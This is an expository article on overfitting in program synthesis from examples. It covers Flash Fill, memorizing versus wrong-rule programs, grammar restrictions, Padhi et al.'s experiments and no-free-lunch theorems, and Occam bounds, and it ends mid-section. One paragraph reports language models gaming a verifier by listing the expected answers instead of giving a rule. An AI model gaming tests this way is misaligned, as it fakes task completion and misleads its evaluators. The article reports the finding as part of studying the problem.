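# Overfitting to Examples in Program Synthesis, and Simplicity as a Remedy

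## Fitting the examples and finding the intended rule

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a description of what it should do. The description can be a logical formula, a partly written program or an English sentence. In programming by example, it is a handful of input-output pairs supplied by the user. A system called a synthesizer searches for a program that reproduces the given outputs, then runs it on the remaining inputs. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) point out in *Program Synthesis* that examples are easy to write and check, even for people who cannot program, while a complete formal specification can be as hard to write as the program itself. But examples are ambiguous, because a great many programs can match the same few pairs and still differ on other inputs.

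Most people encounter program synthesis from examples in spreadsheets. For example, someone has a column of full names and wants a column of initials. They type "AL" beside "Ada Lovelace" and "AT" beside "Alan Turing", and expect the software to fill in the rest.

### From LISP lists to Excel

The first synthesizers of this kind date from the 1970s and wrote short programs in LISP, a language built around lists. Hardy (1975), in *Synthesis of LISP Functions from Examples*, described GAP, a system that took a single input-output pair and inferred the function "obviously" intended by it. Hardy's quotation marks are apt because one pair does not determine the function, even if the intended one is obvious to a LISP programmer.

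*A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples* (Summers, 1977) replaced the appeal to obviousness with a procedure. *Inductive Programming* (Kitzelmann, 2010) illustrates it with a function that drops the last element of a list. The user supplies five examples, with input lists of one to five elements. The system, THESYS, first writes a separate branch for each example. If the list has three elements, for instance, the program returns the first two. This five-branch program reproduces every example, but given a list of six elements, it falls through to its last branch and returns the first four instead of the five the user wanted.

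THESYS then compares the branches. Each one consists of the first element of the list followed by the previous branch applied to the rest of the list. When that relation has held at two successive steps, Summers's method assumes that it will continue to hold and replaces the branches with one recursive function, which works on lists of any length. The assumption is reasonable, but the five examples do not prove it. A user who wanted at most four elements back would have supplied the same pairs. Kitzelmann acknowledges that inductive conclusions are hypotheses that their premises cannot prove.

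The spreadsheet version began on a plane in December 2009, when a fellow passenger asked Sumit Gulwani, a Microsoft researcher, how to merge a column of first names with a column of last names (Gantenbein, *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*). Gulwani did not know, so he looked at the Excel help forums and found that users mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples. His 2011 paper, *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, presented a synthesizer to take the place of the forum expert, and Microsoft released it as Flash Fill in Excel 2013. According to *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* (Ellis and Gulwani, 2017), the company refused to ship it until it could learn common tasks from one example. That is a sensible requirement for a product, but a single example leaves the most ambiguity about which program the user wants.

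### Four programs for two names

Take the column of initials again. At least four programs turn "Ada Lovelace" into "AL" and "Alan Turing" into "AT":

- R1 keeps the capital letters and deletes everything else.
- R2 takes the first letter and the letter after the last space.
- R3 takes the first letter of every word.
- T is a lookup table with two rows, one for each name.

Two further names pull them apart.

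| Input | R1 | R2 | R3 | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace | AL | AL | AL | AL |
| Alan Turing | AT | AT | AT | AT |
| Grace Brewster Hopper | GBH | GH | GBH | no output |
| Ludwig van Beethoven | LB | LB | LvB | no output |

Separating the three rules takes both new names. Hopper's middle name distinguishes only R2 from the other rules, and Beethoven's lowercase "van" distinguishes only R3. The table doesn't show which rule is right, because that depends on what the user wants. Some people want the middle initial and others don't, and "LvB" is a good way to abbreviate Beethoven's name.

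One of Gulwani's test problems is similar. The user wants "IBM" from "International Business Machines", "POPL" from "Principles Of Programming Languages" and "ICSE" from "International Conference on Software Engineering". Gulwani's program is R1, a loop that collects uppercase letters. R2 fails on the first row. R3 also fits the first two rows, because the "Of" is capitalized, so only the third row, where R3 would produce "ICoSE", rules it out.

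### The version space

The version space is the set of all programs in the synthesizer's language that are consistent, meaning they give the right output on every example supplied. This set is usually enormous, and R1, R2, R3 and T are four of its members. Gulwani and colleagues say that Flash Fill's language may contain millions of programs consistent with the single pair "John Smith" to "Smith, J.", most of which do not do what the user meant. They put the upper end for data-cleaning tasks at about 10^20 consistent programs, and Ellis and Gulwani mention cases on the order of 10^100.

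No computer can list that many programs one by one, but a computer can store them compactly because they share parts. Suppose a language offers ten ways to obtain the "A" in "AL" (first character, first capital, and so on) and ten ways to obtain the "L". These combine into a hundred programs, but the synthesizer only needs to store two lists of ten and a note that any entry in the first can be combined with any entry in the second. If the output had ten such pieces, ten lists with a hundred entries in total would represent ten billion programs.

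Each new example can rule out programs that fit the earlier ones. "Take the first character and the fifth" works for "Ada Lovelace", where the fifth character is the L, but fails for "Alan Turing", where it is the space. "Print the letter A, then take the letter after the last space" fits both examples because both names begin with A, but it would turn "Grace Brewster Hopper" into "AH".

In the previous example, the program prints a constant where the user meant it to copy from the input. Ellis and Gulwani report the opposite mistake in PROSE, the software library that grew out of Flash Fill and similar systems. The user wanted "Dr." in front of each name in a column and gave "Dr. Rebecca" as the example. PROSE chose a program that copied the "r" of "Dr." from the first letter of "Rebecca" instead of treating it as a constant, so the next row read "Do. Oliver".

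### Overfitting, and the two ways it happens

Whether overfitting matters depends on which inputs the program will receive. Gulwani describes a forum thread in which a user wanted to extract the phone number from each of a set of messy lines. The expert's first program took the twelve characters after the first "]". It worked on the examples but failed on another line of the user's sheet, which had no bracket. The second program found the first hyphen and took the three characters before it and the eight after, but it failed on the name "GEDA-MARY", which contains a hyphen. The third looked for the pattern ???-???-????, where each question mark stands for any character. The user was satisfied, and the thread closed.

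The third program is too loose, since it would accept letters as a phone number. A stricter version would require digits, and an overly narrow one would require the first three digits to be 865. All three versions may well give the same results on this user's spreadsheet. Gulwani concludes that a synthesizer only needs to find a program that does what the user intends on the inputs the user actually has, rather than the one true program.

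Let x₁ to x_N be all the inputs on which the user intends to run the program, of which the first L come with correct outputs y₁ to y_L. A program p is consistent if p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i up to L. Write f(x) for the output the user wants on input x. The error of p is the share of the N inputs on which p(xᵢ) differs from f(xᵢ), counting a missing output as wrong, and p overfits if it is consistent and its error is above zero. If the inputs are not known in advance, the error is the probability that p gives a wrong output on an input drawn from the source that will supply them. Engineers working on automated program repair use the word in the same way. Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Programming*, describe patches that pass the given tests but fail others.

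On this definition, a strange rule can be harmless. A colleague of Gulwani's had a table of web links with their page hits, and wanted to keep the hits only for links in a "pictures" directory. The synthesizer found a program that counted slashes instead of looking for the word "pictures". It had zero error on that table, because all the picture links there, and no others, had six slashes. But the data were weekly statistics, and the program would have failed if a picture had been filed one directory higher the following week.

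Overfitting covers two different failures. A memorizing program stores the example outputs, either in a lookup table like T or in one branch per example, so it doesn't generalize to new inputs. A wrong general rule does generalize, but not in the way the user intended. If the user wants middle initials, R2 is a wrong general rule. It produces an output for every name in the column, and the output is correct for everyone who has no middle name.

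Testing on a single name held back from the synthesizer is enough to expose T, but it exposes R2 only if that name has a middle part. In a column of a thousand names where three have middle parts, R2 will most likely pass a handful of random checks. R2 makes far fewer errors than T in that column, but T's errors are easier to notice because they leave blank cells.

Memorizing is sometimes the right approach. Another of Gulwani's colleagues needed to map international dialing codes to countries. No rule computes "Albania" from 355, so the correct program is a lookup table.

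### What consistency leaves open

A consistency check runs the program on the examples and compares its outputs with the given ones. Programs that produce the same outputs on the examples get the same result, so the check cannot rank R1, R2 and T. If the language allows a branch for a particular input, a consistent program can also give any output for any new input. For example, R1 with an added exception that prints "ZZ" for "Grace Brewster Hopper" is still consistent with both examples. In a column of a hundred names with two outputs filled in, there are 676^98 (about 10^277) ways to complete the rest using only two-letter outputs, and some consistent program produces each of them.

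More examples can eliminate any particular wrong rule, provided the user happens to supply an input on which it errs, but they never eliminate memorizing. If the user adds "Grace Brewster Hopper" with the output "GBH", R2 no longer fits the examples. Neither does the two-row table T, but a three-row table does, and after a thousand examples a thousand-row table will still fit.

The synthesizer therefore needs something besides the examples to choose among the programs that fit them. *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) treats finding consistent programs as a search problem and choosing which of them to return as a ranking problem. Some systems leave part of the choice to the user. *ValiAssist* (2026) contrasts Wrangler and SUGILITE, which show previews and ask for confirmation, with Flash Fill, which ranks the candidates itself.

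A system that chooses for itself needs a prior, a weighting of programs fixed before it sees any examples. Kitzelmann distinguishes two kinds of bias that do this work. A restriction bias leaves some programs out of reach altogether, which amounts to giving them weight zero. A preference bias orders the programs that remain, and one can model it as a probability distribution over them. If w(p) is the prior weight of program p and the examples contain no mistakes, the weight of p after the examples is

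w(p) / (sum of w(q) over all consistent programs q)

when p is consistent, and zero when it is not. The examples delete programs and leave the proportions among the survivors exactly as they were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R1, R2, R3 and T start with weights of 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.000001, and that no other program fits. After the two examples R1 holds about 44 percent of the total, R2 33 percent, R3 22 percent and T about a hundredth of one percent. R1 leads R2 by four to three because it did so before anyone typed a name. If the user now adds Hopper as "GBH", R2 and T drop out, and R1 and R3 stand at two to one, again as they started.

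A rough prior is enough to rank T low, since almost any preference for short programs over long lists of stored answers will penalize it once there are more than a few examples. Choosing among R1, R2 and R3 is harder, because all three are short and the right choice depends on what people mean by initials. A preference for brevity can even favor the wrong program. Ellis and Gulwani give an example in which the user wants to extract the year from each row of a column, and the first row is "Missing page numbers, 1993". "Take the first number" fits that row and is shorter than a program that recognizes years, but on the next row, "64-67, 1995", it returns 64 instead of 1995.

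A prior can't always help identify the intended rule. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) describes a task whose only example turned "worCiqshrbrgrplzaaBirqvwic" into "wor". The intended rule was to copy everything before the first capital letter, but copying the first three characters also fit. To choose between them, the system had a model predict the output for another string, "htvpAsgrwbsoeigjvtryhtfp", and kept the rule that matched the prediction. The model predicted "htv" instead of the correct "htvp", so the system kept the wrong rule. Knowledge of the world could not have helped because the strings were random letters, and the paper suggests asking the user.

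A language model rewarded for passing visible tests faces the same ambiguity, because a stored list of the tests' answers gets the same reward as the rule that produces them. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models trained with such rewards for a rule that picks out the eastbound trains in a set. Some of the answers listed the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule.

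## Choosing a language that cannot express memorizing programs

The most direct way to avoid getting T back is to search a language in which nobody can write T.

Designers of synthesizers make this choice whenever they define a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language built for one kind of task. Many now use a common format called syntax-guided synthesis, or SyGuS. The user supplies a specification of what the program must do and a grammar, a list of rules for building programs. The synthesizer considers only programs that the grammar can produce. In the format that *Language to Specify Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2014) sets out, the user also states the function's name, its inputs and the type of its output. *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2020) points out that a grammar can even specify which constants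 may appear, and that a smaller grammar makes the search faster.

### Four restrictions, and how T gets around them

T stores the strings "AL" and "AT", so a language whose programs can only copy letters from the input excludes T as written. The language must also exclude single-letter constants, or a program could join "A" to "L". It still allows R1, R2 and R3, which copy all their letters. R2 and R3 need a space to find where words begin, but they never output it. But T can be rewritten to memorize positions instead of letters: "If the name is Ada Lovelace, take characters one and five. If it is Alan Turing, take characters one and six."

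A cap on conditionals limits how many examples a program can memorize. Without loops, a program with k conditionals has at most k + 1 branches, so it can't give each example its own branch if there are more than k + 1 examples. A cap of one is too loose for two names, since "if Ada Lovelace, then AL, otherwise AT" fits both. A cap of zero rules out that program, but it also rules out R1 and R3 unless the language has built-in operations for keeping capitals and splitting text into words. R2 needs no conditional. With only one example, even a cap of zero allows memorizing, because a program that prints "AL" for everyone has no conditionals.

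The designer can also restrict conditions to a fixed list of general features, as some decision-tree synthesizers do. "Has more than two words" and "contains a digit" each have the same value for "Ada Lovelace" and "Alan Turing", so T cannot use them to distinguish the two names. In general, b yes-or-no features sort the inputs into at most 2^b groups, so three features allow a table of at most eight rows. R1, R2 and R3 are unaffected because they don't branch on the whole name. But a feature with many possible values can still identify individual inputs. "Ada Lovelace" has 12 characters and "Alan Turing" has 11, so a table keyed on length fits the examples as well as T does.

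Finally, the designer can remove tests for equality with a particular input. This removes T's conditions and leaves the three rules unchanged. However, weaker tests can often replace equality. "Starts with Ad" picks out Lovelace, and for integers, x ≥ 5 and x ≤ 5 together mean x = 5. *SyGuS-Comp 2016* (2016) describes a benchmark whose target function returns 7 when x is 0 and x − 1 otherwise. Its grammar has integer constants, addition, subtraction and an operator a ? b, which returns a if a is at least zero and b otherwise. The expression (x − 1) ? 7 computes the target function for x ≥ 0 without an equality test.

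Strong arithmetic can make memorizing possible despite all of these restrictions. A polynomial of degree at most n − 1 can pass through any n points with different inputs, so programs in a language with polynomials and arbitrary constants can memorize numerical examples without conditionals. Restricting the constants makes memorizing programs longer but doesn't rule them out. Alur's *Syntax-Guided Program Synthesis* gives the task of clearing the rightmost run of 1s in a binary word, using standard bit operations and constants such as 0 and 1. The three examples turn 00101 into 00100, 01010 into 01000 and 10110 into 10000, and the intended program is x & (1 + (x | (x − 1))). A program can still build the constant 00100 by shifting 1 two places to the left. It can build a whole table of examples that way, though the table takes many more operations than the intended program.

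One way to test a language is to shuffle the example outputs, so that "Ada Lovelace" is paired with "AT" and "Alan Turing" with "AL", and run the synthesizer again. If it finds a consistent program, the language can express memorizing programs. With all four restrictions in place it finds none, because "Ada Lovelace" has no T to copy. A failed search is weaker evidence in a large language, because the synthesizer may have run out of time.

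These restrictions don't help to choose among R1, R2 and R3. They are meant to exclude memorizing programs, and a wrong general rule can satisfy all of them.

### Richer grammars produce more wrong guesses

In *Overfitting in Synthesis* (2019), Padhi, Millstein and colleagues measured how growing the grammar affects synthesizers. They studied counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), in which the user supplies a complete logical specification. The learner starts with no examples. In each round, it proposes a program that fits the examples so far, and a verifier either proves that the program meets the specification on all inputs or returns a counterexample, which is an input on which the program is wrong, together with an acceptable output. The learner adds this pair to its examples and tries again. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) notes that CEGIS tries candidates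 of increasing size, so it tends to return the simplest system possible.

A candidate overfits if it matches the examples and violates the specification. The verifier catches every such candidate, so the user never receives a wrong program, but each one costs a round and enough of them will use up the time limit. For a task S with specification φ and grammar E, and a set Z of examples, Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting as

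Ω(S, Z) = the number of expressions e in E that fit every example in Z but violate φ.

If Ω is zero, any program that fits the examples is correct. Enlarging a grammar never removes a wrong candidate, so if E₁ is contained in E₂, Ω for E₁ is at most Ω for E₂. But in most grammars one can pad a wrong expression with "and true" any number of times, so Ω is either zero or infinite. It is more informative when restricted to expressions up to a fixed size.

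Padhi and colleagues say that their notion does not apply to programming by example, where the examples are the whole specification, so every consistent program satisfies it. If we replace φ with the user's intended function, Ω counts the consistent programs that differ from that function, but there is no verifier to find the inputs on which they differ.

Their experiment used 180 tasks in which the synthesizer had to find a loop invariant. This is a statement that is true before a loop starts, stays true after each pass and is strong enough to prove the condition the program should satisfy at the end. They ran five tools (CVC4, EUSolver, LoopInvGen, SketchAC and Stoch) with six grammars, each containing the previous one, and a limit of 30 minutes per run. The last two columns show LoopInvGen's results on one task, fib_19.

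| Grammar | What it adds | Time on fib_19 | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | = between integers, with "and", "or", "not" | failed | |
| Intervals | <, ≤, >, ≥ | 0.32 s | 19 |
| Octagons | addition, subtraction | 2.49 s | 57 |
| Polyhedra | multiplication by a constant | 2.48 s | 57 |
| Polynomials | multiplication of variables | 55.3 s | 76 |
| Peano | integer division, remainder | 68.0 s | 88 |

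All six grammars can express memorizing programs. Even Equalities allows a program to list points one at a time, as in "(x = 0 and y = 3) or (x = 1 and y = 5)". The main change from row to row is that the grammar can express more wrong general rules.

For every tool, the number of failures first fell as the grammar grew and then rose. Adding multiplication by a constant made CVC4 fail on 21 tasks that it had solved with a smaller grammar, 18 of them with the Intervals grammar. LoopInvGen failed on 10 tasks that it had previously solved when multiplication of variables became available.

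A larger grammar also takes longer to search, so these failures don't establish overfitting on their own. To separate the two causes, Padhi and colleagues recorded the number of rounds LoopInvGen needed. If only the search space matters, each round should take longer but the number of rounds should stay the same. They compared pairs of successful runs on the same task with different grammars, and the richer grammar was slower in 65 percent of pairs. Among those pairs, the number of rounds was unchanged in 67 percent, higher in 27 percent and lower in 6 percent. Among all pairs where the richer grammar needed more rounds, it was also slower in 79 percent.

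So the larger search space explains most of the slowdowns, and overfitting contributes to roughly a quarter of them. That estimate comes from one tool and excludes failed runs, where overfitting might matter most. The fib_19 task shows both effects. LoopInvGen found the same invariant with Polyhedra and with Peano, but with Peano it first tried conditions unrelated to the loop, such as x²y > 1. The number of rounds rose by about half while the time rose 27-fold, so most of the extra time went into longer rounds.

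### The no-free-lunch theorems

Padhi and colleagues also proved that some of this cost is unavoidable. Let X be a finite set of inputs and Y a finite set of outputs, and suppose the grammar can express exactly k different functions from X to Y. A task is m-learnable by a learner if some choice of at most m counterexamples leads that learner to a correct program. This is a generous standard, since the counterexamples can be the most helpful ones available. The theorem says that for any m smaller than |X|, if

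k > Σ (from i = 0 to m) of |X|! |Y|^i / (|X| − i)!

then for every learner there is a task that has a solution in the grammar but is not m-learnable by that learner. A different learner can solve the same task within m counterexamples.

The proof is a counting argument. The sum is the number of possible sequences of at most m counterexamples. A deterministic learner makes one guess after each sequence, so it can guess at most that many functions. If the grammar contains more functions than that, there is some function f the learner never guesses, and it fails when f is the target. A learner that always guesses f first solves the same task on its first guess.

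For example, ten inputs with yes-or-no outputs allow 1,024 functions. For m = 2, the sum is 1 + 20 + 360 = 381. If a grammar can express more than 381 of the functions, every learner limited to two counterexamples will fail on some task. For m = 3, the sum is 6,141, which is more than the number of functions that exist, so the theorem does not show that any learner must fail with three counterexamples.

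A companion theorem concerns Ω directly. In the form given in Padhi's dissertation, some solvable task has Ω above zero for every set of m examples if k > |X|! |Y|^m / (m! (|X| − m)!). With the same ten inputs and m = 3, the bound is 960. A grammar with more than 960 of the functions therefore contains at least one that no three examples can identify, even if someone who knows the answer picks them.

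The versions for infinite sets of inputs require the grammar to express uncountably many functions. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so an ordinary grammar contains only countably many and never meets this condition. These versions therefore don't constrain anything when the inputs are spreadsheet text of unlimited length.

The finite theorems rule out a learner that needs few examples for every function in a rich language, but they allow one that needs few examples for the functions people usually want and many for the rest. Such a learner needs a prior that favors those common functions.

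### Trying small grammars first

Padhi and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which keep the rich grammar available while also trying smaller ones. The first, PLearn, runs copies of a synthesizer in parallel, each with a different grammar, and returns the first solution any of them finds. For a Polyhedra task, it runs four copies, with grammars from Equalities up to Polyhedra. Any solution from a smaller grammar is also a solution in the larger one. With PLearn, all five tools failed less often at a given grammar level, and failures tended to decrease as the grammars grew. But four copies use about four times the processor time, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from extra computing.

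Hybrid enumeration gets a similar result in a single thread. An ordinary enumerative synthesizer tries expressions in order of size. Hybrid enumeration orders combinations of grammar and size by a rough estimate of how many expressions each contains. The estimate is the number of components in the grammar (its variables, constants and operators) raised to the power of the size. For example, if a small grammar has 5 components and a large one has 10, the synthesizer searches size 4 in the small grammar (5⁴ = 625), then size 3 in the large one (10³ = 1,000), then size 5 in the small one (5⁵ = 3,125). It stores the expressions it builds, reuses them in larger ones and never builds the same expression twice. It will eventually find a solution if one exists within the size limit.

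LoopInvGen with hybrid enumeration had a median processor time between 0.97 and 1.04 times that of the original, depending on the grammar. PLearn's processor time rose to 5.49 times that of hybrid enumeration at the Peano level. On the invariant-track benchmarks of the 2018 SyGuS competition, the winning version of LoopInvGen solved 115 tasks in 2,191 seconds. With hybrid enumeration, LoopInvGen solved 117 in 429 seconds, including two that no entrant had solved. Since the processor time per run hardly changed, extra computing can't explain these gains.

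Growing the language step by step also seems to help in programming by example, even though there is no verifier to reject a wrong program from a small grammar. Inala and Singh, in *WebRelate* (2017), used 88 tasks from help forums and the Excel team to test a system that joins web data to spreadsheets. They added examples until the learned program was right on all the other rows. Padhi and colleagues cite Inala and Singh's finding that searching increasingly expressive grammars required significantly fewer examples.

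### What a small language leaves out

Unlike PLearn and hybrid enumeration, a synthesizer with a hard restriction cannot fall back on the full grammar. *Gradient Descent over Metagrammars for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2020) warns that a grammar that is too small may contain no solution, or only solutions too large to be practical. For example, LoopInvGen fails on fib_19 with the Equalities grammar.

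Excluding the intended rule from the language can also cause overfitting. Suppose a language can copy characters and find spaces but has no loops, so it can express R2 but not R1 or R3. A user who wants R1 and supplies the Lovelace and Turing examples will get R2, with no sign that the language cannot express R1. The user will discover the problem only after adding "Grace Brewster Hopper" with "GBH", when the synthesizer reports that no program fits all three examples.

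Some intended programs need what the restrictions forbid. Putting "Dr." in front of a name requires a constant that appears only in the outputs, the function that returns 7 at zero needs a constant and a special case, and the list of dialing codes is a lookup table. So some systems penalize constants instead of banning them.

Another option is to choose a grammar for each task. *Grammar Filtering For Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2020) trains a neural network to predict which parts of a grammar a task needs and how much time dropping the others would save. On the string problems of the 2019 SyGuS competition, where the specification is a set of examples, this cut total synthesis time by 47.65 percent compared with CVC4, the winner. This gain in speed does not show whether the programs were right more often on new inputs.

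General-purpose languages do not prevent memorization. Python has string literals, dictionaries, equality tests and unlimited branching, so a Python program can reproduce any set of examples that don't contradict each other by using a lookup table. Banning dictionaries and long chains of conditionals would not change this, because a program could still store all the answers in one long string and use a little arithmetic to find the right one.

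## How many examples a short program needs

If a language can express memorizing programs, the synthesizer can still penalize them for their length. T needs another row for every example, while R1 stays the same size. The Occam bound, named after William of Occam's advice to prefer simple explanations, uses this difference. It is an upper limit on the error of a consistent program, and it depends on the program's length in bits, L, and the number of examples, N.

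### Deriving the bound

Start with a single program, picked before anyone has seen the examples, whose error is e. The examples are independent random draws from the inputs on which the user will run the program. It gets each one right with probability 1 − e, so it gets all N right with probability

(1 − e)^N ≤ exp(−eN).

In the earlier column of a thousand names, only three have a middle part, so e is 0.003 for R2. R2 has a 98.5 percent chance of fitting five random examples, and it takes about a thousand examples to bring that chance below 5 percent.

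But a synthesizer searches a huge set of programs and returns one that fits the examples. If a thousand wrong programs each have a 1 percent chance of fitting, ten will fit on average. The proof accounts for this with the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

A language can contain infinitely many programs, so the proof gives each one its own share of the allowed risk. Let d be the total risk, say 0.05, and let w(p) be the prior weight of program p, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The share of p is d·w(p). Setting exp(−eN) equal to this share and solving for e gives

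e(p) = (ln(1/w(p)) + ln(1/d)) / N.

A program p whose error is above e(p) fits all N examples with probability less than d·w(p). These probabilities sum to at most d over all programs, so the probability that any such program fits is at most d. So with probability at least 1 − d, every consistent program p has an error of at most e(p), however the synthesizer chooses among them.

Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) proves a more general version for yes-or-no outputs that also covers programs that make mistakes on the examples. With k mistakes, the limit is k/N plus the square root of (ln(1/w(p)) + ln(1/d)) / (2N). Langford calls the weights a "prior", in quotation marks, because they don't have to express anyone's beliefs. The limit holds for any weights, but it is useful only if the program that ends up fitting has a fairly large weight.

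To get weights from lengths, write the programs in a prefix-free code, in which no program's code is the beginning of another's. The sum of 2^(−L) over all programs in such a code is at most 1, so we can set w(p) = 2^(−L). Then ln(1/w(p)) is L ln 2, or about 0.69 L, and the bound becomes

error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / N.

A grammar provides a code of this kind, because an ordered list of the rules used to build a program also shows where the program ends. *Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2021) measures length this way. If a grammar has only four rules, one each for x, +, 1 and 2, each rule takes 2 bits, and the program x + 1 uses three rules, so it takes 6 bits. In a grammar with 16 rules, each rule takes 4 bits, so a program built from 15 rules takes 60 bits.

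### Sixty bits and a lookup table

For a program of 60 bits and d = 0.05, the top of the fraction is 41.6 + 3.0 = 44.6.

| Examples | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14.9 |
| 45 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.45 |
| 892 | 0.05 |
| 4,459 | 0.01 |

The limit of 14.9 is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1, and the bound doesn't fall below 1 until the 45th example. To guarantee an error of at most 5 percent, each additional bit of program length requires about 14 more examples. Increasing the confidence by reducing d from 0.05 to 0.001 adds only 78 examples.

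Most of the 892 examples are needed because the synthesizer searches through many programs. If someone fixes one program first and it then gets N fresh random examples right, the limit on its error rate is ln(1/d)/N. Sixty correct answers in a row then guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate of at most 5 percent, however long the program is, but the synthesizer can't use those 60 examples in its search.

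No choice of weights can bring the number below 60 either, since ln(1/w(p)) is never negative. So the bound can't explain how Flash Fill learns common tasks from one example. That depends on Flash Fill's ranking matching what people usually want, and the bound includes no assumption about that.

If a memorizing program uses c bits per example, its length is at least cN, so its limit is at least c ln 2 + ln(1/d)/N. Adding examples never brings this below c ln 2, which reaches 1 when c is about 1.44. T uses far more bits per example than that. Storing two arbitrary capital letters takes 9.4 bits, not counting the name, so T's limit stays above 6.5 however many rows the table has. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in their chapter *Occam's Razor*, count n + 1 bits per row for a table with n-bit inputs and yes-or-no outputs, and would not expect such a table to predict anything.

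### What the theorem needs

The examples must be independent random draws from the inputs the program will receive in use. Langford describes independence as the only assumption in this theory that nobody can verify. A spreadsheet user who fills in the first two rows hasn't drawn them at random. If the people without middle names come first in the sheet, R2 can fit hundreds of examples from the top and then fail on every row below them. Tests that a programmer writes by hand aren't random draws either.

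The code must also be fixed before anyone sees the examples. Suppose someone looks at a thousand names with their initials, then adds a one-bit instruction to the language that looks up all thousand answers. The formula would give a limit of 0.4 percent for this table, even though it fails on every new name. The proof does not apply here because the weights depend on the examples. Even a code fixed in advance involves a choice, since the same program can be short in one language and long in another.

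When both conditions hold, the bound limits how often the program is wrong, but the program may still not be the intended one. For example, R2 has about a 7 percent chance of fitting all 892 random examples from the column of a thousand names. This is consistent with the theorem, because R2's error of 0.3 percent is well below 5 percent.

### Simple programs or scarce ones

The proof uses length only to get weights that add up to at most 1, and does not rely on simple rules being more likely to be true. Short programs get large weights because there are so few of them. Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, argues that any small set fixed in advance would work as well. For example, someone could name a thousand programs, each a million bits long, and give each a weight of 1/1,000. Any of them that fits the examples then has almost exactly the same limit as a 10-bit program.

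Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, proves a very similar theorem that, interpreted in the usual way, would justify preferring complex hypotheses, and concludes that the original theorem doesn't support Occam's razor at all. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, object that a language with no limit on program length has no most complex programs to prefer. Shalizi doubts this objection because Herrmann's algorithms are well defined once someone fixes a representation, and the original algorithms depend on the representation too.

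Keinath-Esmail and Louis also give a more practical reply. If a learner keeps raising its length limit, its search will eventually include any target program. An arbitrary small set will include the target only if the person who chose the set already knew something about it. This is a good reason for a synthesizer to try short programs first, but it isn't evidence that short programs are right, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann on this. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defends a qualified justification of Occam's razor that treats simplicity as a property of a whole class of hypotheses rather than of any single one.

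A long program can be accurate even when the bound guarantees nothing about it. A complete table of dialing codes makes no errors, yet the bound on its error rate can be far above 1. Langford proves that no bound computed only from the weights, the number of examples, the number of mistakes and the allowed risk can be significantly tighter in general. More information can tighten it a great deal. In the extreme case where every program in the language behaves identically, 60 examples guarantee an error rate of at most 5 percent for programs of any length. Ordinary languages have some of this redundancy because many different programs compute the same function, but the union bound counts each of them separately.

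### Occam learning

So far the synthesizer has been free to take as long as it likes to find a short program. For some kinds of hypotheses, including finite automata, finding the shortest consistent one is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it in a reasonable time for large problems. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, showed that a nearly shortest hypothesis is enough. Their definition, as Keinath-Esmail and Louis restate it, has two constants, a ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ b < 1. Given N examples of a target whose length is at most s, an Occam algorithm returns a consistent hypothesis of length at most

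s^a · N^b

and runs in time polynomial in the length of the sample. A method that always finds the shortest hypothesis meets the length condition with a = 1 and b = 0. A lookup table doesn't meet it, because its length grows in proportion to N, which would need b = 1.

Putting this length into the Occam bound and leaving out the small term for d gives

N ≥ (s^a · ln 2 / e)^(1/(1−b)).

With s = 60, a = 1 and an error of 5 percent, b = 0 requires 832 examples, while b = 1/2 requires about 692,000. Both numbers are polynomial in s, which is all the theory requires, but few users could supply 692,000 examples. As b approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit.

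*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer et al., 1989) extended the theory to shapes such as polygons, and measured complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of hypotheses can label in every possible way. With this measure, a partial converse also holds. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) builds on work by Board and Pitt to show that every efficiently learnable class has an Occam algorithm if it is closed under exception lists. A class is closed in this sense if changing any hypothesis's output on a finite list of inputs gives another hypothesis in the class. Adding a special case for Grace Brewster Hopper to R1 is a change of this kind. Occam learning therefore allows some memorizing, as long as the number of exceptions grows more slowly than the number of examples.

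Ji and colleagues adapted the definition to synthesizers. A synthesizer is an Occam solver if there are positive constants C and g such that, for every target program of length s, every set of N inputs and every r between 0 and 1/2, the program it returns has length at most

C · s^a · N^b · (ln(1/r))^g

with probability at least 1 − r. Unlike the 1987 definition, this one allows random choices in the search and sets no limit on running time. Ji and colleagues wanted a standard that could separate good synthesizers from bad ones. The usual standard in learning theory, "probably approximately correct" learning, requires a small error with high probability from a reasonable number of examples. When the set of programs is finite, every synthesizer that returns consistent programs meets its requirement on the number of examples.

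Ji and colleagues prove that a synthesizer that always returns the smallest consistent program meets the new standard, which makes it an Occam solver, while one that picks a consistent program at random does not. They also prove that Eusolver, a leading synthesizer for programs with conditionals, fails the standard. But the standard doesn't fix the constants, so a user who knows that a synthesizer meets it still can't work out how many examples to supply.

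### Computing the number during the search

Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021), in *SYNGUAR*, compute that number while the synthesizer runs. They give every program in a finite set H the same weight, so ln(1/w(p)) becomes ln|H|, where |H| is the number of programs in the set. The number of examples needed is then

(ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e.

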